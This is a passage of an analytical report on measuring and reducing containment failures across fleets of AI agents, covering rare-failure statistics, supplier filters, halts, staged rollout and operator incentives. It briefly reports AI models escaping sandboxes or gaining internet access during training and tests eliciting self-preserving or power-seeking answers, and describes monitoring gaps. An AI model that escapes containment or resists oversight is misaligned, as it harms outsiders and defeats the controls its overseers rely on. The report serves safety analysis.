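Assessors start out thinking some failure rates more plausible than others. They may know how a system works, how carefully its developers built it and how similar systems have performed. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such evidence helps, but concluded that even combined with testing, it could not justify claiming that complex software has the reliability that aviation requires.

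The target for an AI fleet is less extreme, so prior evidence can provide more of the support for meeting it. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop et al., 2011) considers an expert who is confident, but not certain, that a failure rate is below some limit, and assumes the worst about whatever the expert leaves open. Suppose the expert is 90% sure that the yearly failure rate is at most 1 in a million. The remaining 10% might mean certain failure, so this judgement alone cannot support a claim that the yearly chance of failure is below about 10%.

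A clean record quickly improves the claim, because a very bad system would already have failed. Even under the least favourable assumptions consistent with the assessor's 90% confidence, about 40,000 failure-free deployment-years bring the expected failure rate down to 2 in a million. An assessor who began with no opinion would need about 500,000. The fleet of 5,000 could collect 40,000 deployment-years in eight years, if all its deployments had the same failure rate and nothing important changed. The initial 90% confidence is hard to justify, however, because AI operators have no long history of similar systems.

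Layered safety arguments replace one rate that is too small to measure with several larger ones. If three safeguards each miss at most 1% of dangerous actions, testers can show this for each safeguard with about 300 tests and no misses. But the combined rate also depends on any weakness that the three share. Testers would need 3 million tests to show, by testing alone, that such a weakness occurs in no more than one case in a million, which is as many as they would need to measure the combined rate directly.

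Some guarantees do not depend on measuring a rate. Touzet and colleagues compared the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine sectors, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm requirements for certain unacceptable events. They argue that such guarantees are hard to give for current AI models because developers cannot explain a model's behaviour from its design. A computer without network hardware comes closer to a guarantee, since it blocks one route out whatever the model does, but it cannot be used for most of the work that operators want agents to do.

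### Reactor predictions and the record

Nuclear engineers have used layered calculations since the 1970s to estimate how often a reactor core will melt. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), written for the US nuclear regulator, put the chance at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, so the expected number of core melts at that rate was about 0.7. Five cores had melted by then, one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011.

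How far the prediction was off depends on the count.

| What is counted | Events | Approximate reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors, worldwide to 2011 | 5 | 14,500 | 1 in 2,900 |
| Accidents, worldwide to 2011 | 3 | 14,500 | 1 in 4,800 |
| Accidents, worldwide to 2026 | 3 | 21,000 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Accidents, United States to 2011 | 1 | 3,600 | 1 in 3,600 |

One tsunami disabled all three Fukushima reactors, so three accidents are a better count of independent events than five reactors. If the predicted rate had been right worldwide, the chance of three or more accidents by 2011 would have been about 4%. The American record alone is much weaker evidence, because the chance of at least one accident would have been about 16%. Stopping the count just after a disaster also makes the rate look worse, as the third row shows.

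Defenders of the predictions object that Chernobyl's Soviet design was quite unlike that of the American plants in the study. Critics reply that the usual list of core melts leaves out partial melts in early reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966. *How safe is nuclear power?* (Rose and Sweeting, 2016) estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no sign that the industry had become safer by learning from accidents.

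The record does not establish the failure rate of a modern reactor, but it gives reason to distrust a fleet estimate that counts only the failures its engineers thought of. Many reactor studies covered faults inside the plant and left out floods and earthquakes. Crewed spaceflight has a similar gap. An engineer writing for MIRI notes that NASA accepts at most a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission, but the actual failure rate of crewed launches is closer to 1 in 100.

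### Forecasting rare behaviour in AI models

AI developers can measure some things that reactor engineers cannot. They can ask a model the same question thousands of times, or read off the probability it assigns to a particular answer. With the second method, they can measure a 1 in a million chance of a harmful answer even if the model never gives that answer during the test.

The forecasts by Jones and colleagues mentioned earlier rely on this. They found that the probability of a harmful answer from the riskiest query grows predictably with the number of queries. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁵ chance. The exponent has fallen by a sixth, from 6 to 5. Under their rule, it falls by another sixth with each further tenfold increase, to about 4.2 for 10,000 queries and 3.5 for 100,000. The riskiest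 of 100,000 queries would therefore have about a 1 in 3,000 chance.

When they forecast misuse risks at 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also tested whether system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a particular job, could lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

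Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer, which corresponds to fleet risk, were less precise. With 1,000 test queries, they were typically off by a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for the simpler method. If a forecast of 0.01 expected failures across an AI fleet were too low by a factor of 20, the fleet risk would be about 18% instead of 1%.

The largest simulated deployment had 500,000 queries, but a popular service handles billions a day. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale but could not check it. They also assumed that the test queries and later queries came from the same source, so their results do not cover new uses or attackers who adapt to the model's answers. Neither the harmful texts nor the multiple-choice answers were containment failures.

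Researchers have since developed ways to estimate the rates of much rarer behaviour. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a model before and after further training meant to make the code it writes more secure. In their main example, 2,000 samples from each version typically contained no failures, so direct testing could not show whether the training had helped.

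The method reverses the effect of the training and exaggerates the reversal until failures become common. In the example, 124 of 1,024 samples from the altered model failed. The probabilities of those failing answers show how quickly failures become rarer as the alteration is undone, which gives an estimate of the failure rate for the original versions. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct sampling, including rates of a few in 100,000. The worst estimate was about one-eighth of the sampled rate.

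The method needs the full probabilities from both versions of the model. Suppliers of hosted models have these, but most outside auditors do not. Reichherzer and colleagues tested it on one small open-weight model, with fixed prompts and short pieces of code.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unaltered and repeatedly shift sampling towards half-written answers that seem to be heading for a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion by splitting a rare event into a chain of more common steps. For example, six successive steps that each have a 1 in 10 chance make up an event with a 1 in a million chance.

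The fleet target for a deployment with 100 runs a year is 1 in 50 million runs, which is within that range. But these methods estimate the chance of a specified output under specified conditions. An agent's run can include thousands of actions in a changing environment, and a containment failure can take a form that nobody thought to specify.

### When past evidence stops counting

Eight years without a failure are good evidence only about the system that ran during that time. If the supplier replaces the model every four months, the fleet of 5,000 runs each version for about 1,670 deployment-years. Even with no failures, this shows at best that the failure rate is below about 1 in 560 per deployment-year, a limit 900 times the target.

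Evidence from older versions can still count, but only if there is very strong reason to think the new version is no worse. Suppose each year's new model has a 1% chance of a flaw that raises every deployment's yearly failure rate to 1 in 1,000. In a year with the flaw, at least one failure would be almost certain, so this risk alone would use up the 1% target. In aviation, the FAA expects anyone who modifies a certified aircraft to assess at least how the change affects the existing safety assessment. An AI fleet would need a similar assessment of each new model before the update reaches thousands of deployments at once.

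An agent's work can also change while its model stays the same, and tests of Mythos 5.1 showed how much a failure rate can depend on the task. An operator that gives an existing agent a new tool, or access to the company's payment system, may have to start the agent's record again. For this reason, Banerjee and Raju (2026) argue in *CENTRY* that an assessor should keep updating a system's estimated risk for as long as it is in use.

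Attackers can make old evidence misleading even if neither the model nor the task changes. A million ordinary runs without a failure are weak evidence that containment will hold the first time a criminal uses a newly discovered trick. Once the trick is public, the failure rate can rise across the fleet within days.

A body responsible for the whole fleet could not keep its estimate current without regular information from every operator.

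| What each operator would report | Why the estimate needs it |
|---|---|
| Number of deployments and runs | A failure count means nothing without the exposure |
| Model version and the date of each change | Shows which past evidence still applies |
| Tools, permissions and network access | Determines what the model could reach |
| Safeguards in use, including any that staff have switched off | Separates strong operators from weak ones |
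| Sandbox product, cloud host and contractors | Reveals causes shared with other operators |
| Failures and near misses | Updates the failure rate |
| Share of activity that someone monitors | Allows a correction for undetected failures |

The reports would also need a common definition of failure, since definitions can differ even for single answers. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* calculates expected failures under three definitions. The narrowest covers only harmful answers, and the broadest also includes gibberish and any failure to refuse.

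Even a small number of missing reports could undermine the guarantee. If 4,950 operators met the target and 50 sent no reports, those 50 could each have a yearly failure rate of 1 in 1,000 without anyone knowing. Fleet risk would then be about 6% instead of 1%. Operators whose servers outsiders cannot trace to an owner are among the least likely to report.

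## What the model's supplier can control centrally

Operators who send no reports are less of a concern if the supplier can protect their deployments without their help. A central control is a safeguard that one organization applies to many deployments at once, such as a filter on a hosted model or an automatic update. It protects the deployments it reaches, whether or not their operators are careful.

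### How much a central control can achieve

Three numbers describe a central control. Its reach, r, is the share of the fleet's expected failures that come from deployments it covers. Its effectiveness, k, is the share of those failures that it stops. The control can also fail, with a yearly probability f. While it works, the expected number of failures falls from S to

S × (1 − r × k)

Suppose 5,000 deployments each have a yearly failure rate of 1 in 5,000, so that S is 1 and fleet risk is 63%. A control that covers all of them and stops 95% of failures lowers S to 0.05 and fleet risk to about 5%. If it covers only 70% of the risk, S is 0.335 and fleet risk is 28%. Raising its effectiveness from 95% to 100% would then lower fleet risk only to 26%, while extending its coverage from 70% to 80% would lower it to 21%.

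Reach is the share of the risk that a control covers, which can be quite different from the share of operators it covers. In the uneven fleet described earlier, a control that covered every operator except the 50 riskiest would reach 99% of operators but only half of the risk. Fleet risk would fall from 63% to 41%.

Suppose the control has a 2% chance of failing in any year. If it fails, it may stop protecting deployments for the whole year, or it may cause every deployment it covers to fail.

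| Control that stops 95% of failures | Fleet risk, full reach | Fleet risk, 70% reach | Expected failures, full reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fails | 4.9% | 28% | 0.05 |
| 2% chance of a year without protection | 6.0% | 29% | 0.07 |
| 2% chance of harm everywhere | 6.8% | 30% | 100 |

Fleet risk is similar in all three rows, but the expected number of failures differs. If every failure is equally harmful, the control in the last row is about 100 times worse than having none, and it would be better than none only if it harmed the whole fleet less than once in 5,300 years. But a broken control more often stops deployments from working than lets models escape, and an outage usually does less harm than a containment failure.

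| Control | Operators it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted filters | All customers of the hosted model | Partners with reduced filters, traffic exempted by mistake |
| Restricted access | Everyone who needs the supplier's approval | Failures at approved organisations |
| Safe defaults | Operators who keep the original settings | Operators who change them, older installations |
| Automatic updates | Installations that accept them | Machines with updates switched off |
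| Remote halt or withdrawal | All users of the hosted model | Programs that an agent has already started |

None of these controls reliably reaches a copy of an open-weight model on an operator's own machine.

### Filters and restricted access

Hosted filters have the widest reach because every request passes through the supplier's systems. Usage rules can also reach beyond the supplier's direct customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) covers customers who get Claude from cloud providers and authorised resellers, as well as people who use products built on Claude.

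Detection after the event has more gaps. Anthropic's 30-day data retention covers its most capable models, the Mythos class, on every platform that offers them. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, organisations with zero-retention agreements keep their old terms for all other models. In September, Anthropic restored zero retention for eligible customers on Fable 5 and 5.1 until its new system of customer-held logs is ready. Filters can still block dangerous requests from these customers in the meantime.

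Restricted access works by reducing the number of deployments. Anthropic released a model for general use, Fable 5, with filters that block high-risk work. It gave a small number of trusted partners Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model without the relevant filters. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI likewise gives only vetted researchers and partners unrestricted access to its models with strong hacking skills.

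An earlier preview of Mythos went to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot. If each had a yearly failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the rate in the opening example, the chance of at least one failure among them would be 14% a year. With 1,500 organisations it would be 78%. Suppliers have good reasons to expand these programmes, since users of the preview reported more than 10,000 critical security flaws in their own systems. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access with reduced filters for security teams that qualify. Each new member strengthens the defenders but also adds to the risk that the filters do not cover.

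Strict filters can also end up covering fewer deployments. Anthropic acknowledges that its general models block most cybersecurity work, including legitimate work. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database, called the restrictions on Fable "deeply wrong" because they blocked harmless AI research and often even medical questions. Reece (2026) quotes the complaint and notes that Anthropic has since stopped secretly rerouting requests related to language models.

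Suppose a filter that stops 95% of failures covers the whole fleet, so that fleet risk is 5% of its unfiltered level. The supplier replaces it with one that stops 99%, but operators who account for a tenth of the unfiltered risk find the new filter so annoying that they switch to unfiltered models. Fleet risk then rises to about 11%.

### Conditions for partners with reduced safeguards

A supplier can also set conditions for partners who test its models without the usual filters. In August 2026, after the incidents in outside test environments, Anthropic introduced practices that include the rules on sandboxes, supervision and live monitoring described earlier. It had paused external cyber evaluations and resumed them under these terms.

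The sandbox's only outside connection should be to the model, and partners should keep the access keys for that connection outside the sandbox. Before a test, the model examines the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This attempt takes place without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, so that a successful escape leads only into another closed environment.

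Partners should also check that the task can be solved, since impossible tasks contributed to the AISI and OpenAI incidents. The prompt should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claim that the model has no access. The instruction still applies if a misconfigured network makes the claim false. The live monitor should be given the permitted scope and should cover the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic.

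These practices would have addressed most of the known causes of the earlier incidents, but they apply to few operators. They don't cover customers who use filtered models such as Fable 5, and Anthropic was still preparing companion practices for partners who use Mythos 5 for purposes other than evaluation. A supplier can refuse access to a partner that breaks its promises, but only after it learns that the partner has broken them.

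### Defaults and automatic updates

Computer security companies and researchers have measured how much protection people get when they don't have to arrange it themselves. In early 2017, for example, Google began requiring its employees to use security keys, small devices that confirm a login and work only with the genuine website. Google told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since the requirement began. By the 3/N rule, about 125,000 employee-years without an account lost to phishing suggest a true rate below roughly 1 in 40,000 a year. There was no comparison group, and Google did not say how many accounts it had lost before.

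*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts and compared the extra checks that Google used when a login looked suspicious. Checks tied to a device, such as a phone, stopped all automated attacks and over 94% of phishing attacks. Some checks based on personal knowledge stopped as few as 10% of phishing attacks.

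But a strong safeguard does little if few people use it. In early 2018, a Google engineer said that fewer than 10% of active accounts had two-step login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. During 2021, Google switched it on automatically for more than 150 million people, and the number of compromised accounts among them fell by half. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. In the model with S = 1, a voluntary safeguard that stops 95% of failures but covers 10% of the risk leaves fleet risk at 60%, while one that stops half of failures but covers everyone lowers it to 39%.

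The evidence on closed-by-default storage is more dramatic but weaker. In November 2018, Amazon introduced settings that override any instruction to make stored files public. The security firm Digital Shadows had found 16 million exposed files in Amazon's storage service in 2018, but found fewer than 2,000 in May 2019. Over roughly the same period, the total it found across all types of storage rose by about half, so a general improvement is unlikely to explain the fall. But such a fast fall may also reflect changes in how the firm searched or in what Amazon let it see. In 2023, Amazon applied the settings by default to all new storage, but not to existing storage.

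*Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (Duebendorfer and Frei, 2009) compared how quickly users of different web browsers received updates, using the version numbers that visitors' browsers sent to Google's servers. Three weeks after a release, the new version was in use by 97% of active users of Chrome, which updated itself silently, and 24% of active users of Opera, which then required users to reinstall the program. Chrome users may have differed from Opera users, but the gap is so large that this probably doesn't explain most of it.

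Notices to operators achieve less. In 2014, after researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, Durumeric and colleagues scanned the internet for vulnerable servers and emailed a random half of the operators they could contact. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, they report that 39.5% of the notified operators had fixed the flaw about a week later, compared with 26.8% of the others. The emails had a real effect and cost very little to send, but most of the notified operators were still vulnerable. If all of a fleet's risk came from one such flaw, such notices would lower fleet risk from 63% to about 56%.

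AI suppliers can use the same methods, but many users change the defaults, as they did with Claude Code's approval step and Ollama's local-only setting. A default protects operators who have no reason to change it. Those who need remote access to Ollama would be safer if it required a password before accepting outside connections.

Automatic updates matter more as AI shortens the time attackers need. Axios reports that in Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public. Organisations in Verizon's data took a median of 43 days to fully fix flaws that criminals were already exploiting. The supplier of a hosted model can change it for every customer much faster than that, but can't do the same for the tools and network settings around it.

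### Halting or withdrawing a model

A supplier can also cut off a model that is already misbehaving. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), staff or monitoring software mark a job for termination, and the computers that run the model refuse that job's next request. The delay occurs because those computers briefly store earlier permissions.

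The 35 seconds exclude the time needed to notice the problem and decide what to do. On 20 September, before OpenAI announced the system, a research model gained limited internet access during training. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. By comparison, the malicious package in Anthropic's July review spread to 15 systems in about one hour.

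Faster decisions require either more automatic halts or more staff. Automatic halts also interrupt harmless work, and a review stage that removes false alarms can remove real ones. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August report, thezvi (2026) notes that the second stage of one monitoring system cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 but lost most of the real alarms in two of the tested cases.

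Control Room covers OpenAI's research. The company says its public services are more centralised and that it can already take them offline. To cut off individual customers, suppliers rely on suspending accounts, and they sometimes suspend the wrong people. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans and overturned 1,700, or roughly 3%. This figure is a share of appeals, so it does not show how many bans were mistaken.

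Stopping a model has limits even when the decision is correct. It doesn't retrieve stolen data, and a program that an agent has already started on another computer can keep running without the model. It also cuts off hospitals and banks that depend on the model, along with the operator who caused the problem.

### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons work show how a central control can fail without anyone noticing. These filters guard against misuse, not containment failures, but a filter for agents could fail in the same way. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic first released models with these filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not work on any traffic from the platforms it used to collect human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had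 access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

The cause was a marker meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so no review process received the traffic. Anthropic had planned several layers of protection in May 2025, including real-time filters, later monitoring and access controls, and the marker disabled the first two at once. Access controls were also weak, since outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated people Anthropic worries about.

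After discovering the gap, Anthropic had a Claude model check every message people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few touched on knowledge that could be used for good or harm. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, but it also thinks other gaps of this kind are now more likely to exist.

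The filters worked as well as before where they were applied, but they covered less than Anthropic believed. Its February risk report left out the feedback platforms entirely. thezvi was troubled less by the mistake than by how long such mistakes last and how widely they apply. If someone claimed to have got past the filters, thezvi would seriously consider that the person had avoided them rather than defeated them.

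The loss of protection is proportional to how long the failure goes unnoticed. A supplier could send a harmless test request through every route to the model each day and check that the filter blocks it. The route through the feedback platforms would then have failed its first test in May 2025. The supplier would also need a complete list of routes, because it can't test those it doesn't know about.

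OpenAI designed Control Room to fail in the opposite way, which engineers call failing closed. If the system breaks down or someone tampers with it, the research computers refuse all requests by default. This prevents a silent loss of protection, but a fault in the control stops everything that depends on it, which a research laboratory can accept more easily than a hospital can.

### Bad updates and staged rollout

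The CrowdStrike outage is the best-known example of a protective system causing widespread harm. On 19 July 2024, the security company sent a faulty file to its software on Windows computers, many of them at airlines, banks and hospitals. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of all Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the machines crashed every time they started, before they could receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

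CrowdStrike found that a bug in its checking software had let the faulty file through. The company had then sent the file to all customers at once. Some customers had chosen to run an older version of the program as a precaution, but that setting did not apply to this type of file, so their computers crashed too.

AI services have had milder versions of this problem. In July 2025, OpenAI sent out a code change meant for a system that mainly handled low-priority work but also served some live products. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) reports disruptions of about 20 and 35 minutes, which ended when OpenAI restored the old code. OpenAI traced another outage to a protective circuit breaker that had paused some automatic changes. When the breaker was released, the queued changes all took effect at once and removed many of the computers running OpenAI's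 models from service.

The usual remedy is a staged rollout, in which the supplier sends an update to a small group first, waits, and continues only if nothing goes wrong. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of its customers' machines and stopped when they crashed, its faulty update would have disabled about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

AI developers release whole models in a similar way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. Employees then use the model for real work, giving it access to the internet and the company's code, before customers get it.

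OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for very long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, developed new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

Staged rollout is much less effective at catching rare failures. Suppose an update raises every deployment's yearly rate of containment failure to 1 in 1,000, and the supplier tries it on 50 deployments for a month. The expected number of failures in the trial is 0.004, so the supplier has a 99.6% chance of seeing none. Once all 5,000 deployments have the update, about five will fail each year. Near misses may be more informative. If blocked attempts to leave the sandbox were 1,000 times as common as successful ones, the trial would have a 98% chance of showing at least one. The first group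 should also include some operators with weak safeguards, because those who volunteer for early updates probably have better safeguards than most.

Waiting is also dangerous if the update fixes a flaw that criminals are already using. If each unprotected deployment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing per day, holding the fix back from 4,950 of them for a week adds about 3.5 expected failures. A supplier may prefer to test for hours instead of days, or to block the attack with a hosted filter while it tests the full repair.

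### Models that the supplier cannot recall

Almost none of these controls work on an open-weight model. The supplier can publish a corrected version, but each operator decides whether to install it. If someone discovers a dangerous weakness a year after release, the old copies will keep running, and the supplier won't know where they are.

Estimates of how widely open-weight models are used vary with what is counted. OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to many models, found in late 2025 that open-weight models handled about a third of its traffic. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic, put their share of business use at 11% at about the same time, down from 19% a year earlier. OpenRouter's figure leaves out copies that people run on their own machines, such as the exposed Ollama servers. It does include many models run by hosting companies,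 which could filter traffic or close accounts even though the model's original developer cannot, so some central control can remain.

Supporters of open weights argue that relying on a single supplier is dangerous. A faulty update or outage at one company doesn't affect operators who run their own copies, and no company can cut them off. Evidence about a fixed version is also easier to collect, because it doesn't become outdated each time a supplier changes the model. Operators can also run the weights on a computer with no network connection, which is impossible with a hosted model. The benefit of avoiding a single supplier is smaller if most operators choose the same few models.

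Open weights also allow scrutiny that the supplier cannot refuse. Outside auditors can, for example, get the full output probabilities that some methods for estimating rare failures need. Access to closed models can end. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release, although AISI had found serious problems in the previous version. At the time, only selected American organisations could use the new version. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. A government or company elsewhere has a practical reason to want a model that a foreign supplier cannot withdraw, and a hospital may want one that never sends patient records outside the hospital.

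The case against publishing weights is strongest for severe or irreversible harm. Scrutiny helps only if someone can act on what it finds, and a fix for published weights reaches only the operators who install it. An operator can strip out the safety training, run no filter and keep no logs. A supplier that hosts the model has at least some chance of detecting misuse, and Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse that the company found among its own users between December 2025 and August 2026. A criminal who runs a private copy leaves no trail with the supplier. The weakest operators would also gain most from protection they don't have to set up.

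Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that the risk of open models should be judged against what people could already do with closed models and other existing tools. They found that most studies of the dangers had not measured this added risk. Their point is persuasive for a weak model that resembles many others. For a model with new and dangerous abilities, the added risk could be large, and the supplier has to judge that risk before release because it can't take the weights back.

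Governments and companies have not settled on one position on releasing model weights openly. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended monitoring the risks of open weights instead of immediately restricting their release, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged releasing them. OpenAI published two open-weight models the following month but keeps its strongest models closed. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2024 that open release was safer than the alternatives, then wrote in 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it published.

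A supplier could offer a model only as a hosted service for a year before deciding whether to publish its weights. If the supplier could detect failures reliably and found none across 5,000 deployments that year, it could be 95% confident that the average failure rate was below about 1 in 1,700 per deployment-year. But that rate would apply to the model running with filters and monitoring, and operators who downloaded the weights could run the model without them.

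## Rules, inspection and insurance for weak operators

Where a supplier's controls don't apply, containment depends on what each operator is willing to pay for. Suppose a small company's deployment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a containment failure each year, and a failure would cost the company $200,000 and outsiders $20 million. A better sandbox costs $5,000 a year and prevents 90% of failures. It saves the company only $180 a year on average (0.001 × 0.9 × $200,000), so the company has no financial reason to buy it. The average savings rise to $18,180 a year when outsiders' losses are included, more than three times the sandbox's cost.

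### Who sets the level of safety

Economists expect people to contribute too little to anything shared, because each person hopes that others will contribute enough. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) showed that the severity of this free riding depends on how the contributions combine. Suppose each landowner on a low island maintains one stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so an owner who skimps can't rely on the neighbours' work. Free riding is therefore milder in a weakest-link system like this than in one where contributions add up. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the same pattern in experiments.

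Varian models participants who differ in their benefit–cost ratio, which is the value of a reliable system to a participant divided by the cost of a unit of effort. If reliability depends on total effort, the participant with the highest ratio makes all the effort. In a weakest-link system, the participant with the lowest ratio sets the level for everyone, since nobody gains by doing more. Such a system tends to become less reliable as it grows, because the lowest ratio in a larger group is usually lower.

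On the island, a careless owner gets flooded too, but many AI operators escape most of the harm their carelessness causes. If a company's agent breaks into a stranger's server, the stranger suffers most of the harm, so the company's benefit–cost ratio for containment may be close to zero.

### An example with two operators

Even operators who would suffer from a failure may not protect themselves if one can spread to them from another operator. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) begins with the example of airline baggage. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag that had started in Malta and changed planes at Frankfurt and London without being inspected at either airport.

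Their numerical example also applies to two AI operators whose agents exchange data. Each year, an operator without a safeguard has a 20% chance of a failure that starts in its own systems and a 10% chance of passing one to the other operator. A failure costs the operator it hits $1 million, and a second one in the same year adds no further loss. The safeguard costs $185,000 a year and prevents every failure that would start in the operator's own systems, but none that arrives from the other operator. The probabilities are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple.

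| Who buys the safeguard | Expected yearly cost to A | Expected yearly cost to B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | $185,000 | $185,000 |
| Only A | $285,000 | $200,000 |
| Neither | $280,000 | $280,000 |

Buying the safeguard saves A $15,000 if B has it too, but leaves A $5,000 worse off if B doesn't. The two can therefore get stuck without it, although each would be $95,000 better off if both bought it. A fine of slightly over $5,000 for going without the safeguard would lead both to buy it, so neither would pay the fine. A subsidy of the same size would also work, but somebody would have to pay it every year.

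Now suppose the safeguard costs A $150,000 and B $230,000, perhaps because B has older systems. A buys it whatever B does, but B never buys it, because it would save B only $200,000.

| Policy | Cost to A | Cost to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $250,000 | $200,000 | $450,000 |
| A pays $31,000 towards B's safeguard | $181,000 | $199,000 | $380,000 |
| A cuts its connection to B | $150,000 | $200,000 | $350,000, plus the lost value of the connection |
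| Both must have the safeguard and a $40,000 audit | $190,000 | $270,000 | $460,000 |

The subsidy leaves both operators better off. Excluding B is better still if the connection is worth less than $30,000 a year. The general rule costs more than doing nothing, because A pays for an audit that does not reduce its risk. A common rule makes more sense when operators are alike, as in the first version of the example, or when nobody can tell which ones are weak.

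When a failure at any operator can reach all the others, an operator's incentive to buy protection shrinks quickly as the number of unprotected operators grows. In Kunreuther and Heal's model, the safeguard is worth $200,000 to an operator if everyone else is protected, about $77,000 if nine others are not, and only about $1,100 if 49 are not, because a failure will then almost certainly arrive from outside anyway.

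The same effect can help a regulator. If the safeguard costs $100,000, an operator will buy it once no more than six others lack it. In a group of 50, the regulator would only have to persuade 43, because the other seven would then buy it out of self-interest. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, derive conditions for this kind of tipping when the participants differ.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

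After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American nuclear operators recognised that the actions of any one company affected them all, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The operators founded INPO that December to inspect one another, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States has joined.

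The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the institute as a possible model for the oil industry. Every two years, about 20 inspectors spent two weeks at each of the 66 nuclear sites. A third were permanent staff, a third were on long loans from the industry, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The institute posted useful lessons for all members but removed the plant's name.

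INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president read out all the grades in private to the heads of the 26 companies. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 meant a shutdown. Companies sometimes lent staff to a struggling plant, in effect subsidizing the weakest operator. The public never saw the grades, but INPO told the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about serious problems at particular plants.

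INPO's power became clear at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From 1984 onwards, inspectors reported widespread safety problems and employees sleeping on the job. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner proposed a plan for reopening it, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

Insurance adds a financial penalty. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a member-owned insurer, can see INPO's grades and charges less for well-rated plants. Any company that left INPO would have to arrange equivalent oversight or risk losing its cover. NEIL provides essentially all property insurance for American nuclear utilities, according to a rating agency quoted in Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024).

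A shared insurer can get operators to buy a safeguard when separate insurers can't. In the first version of the two-operator example, A's own insurer would cut A's premium by only $180,000 while B was unprotected, and the safeguard costs more than that. An insurer that covers both operators can require both to buy the safeguard and give each a $200,000 discount.

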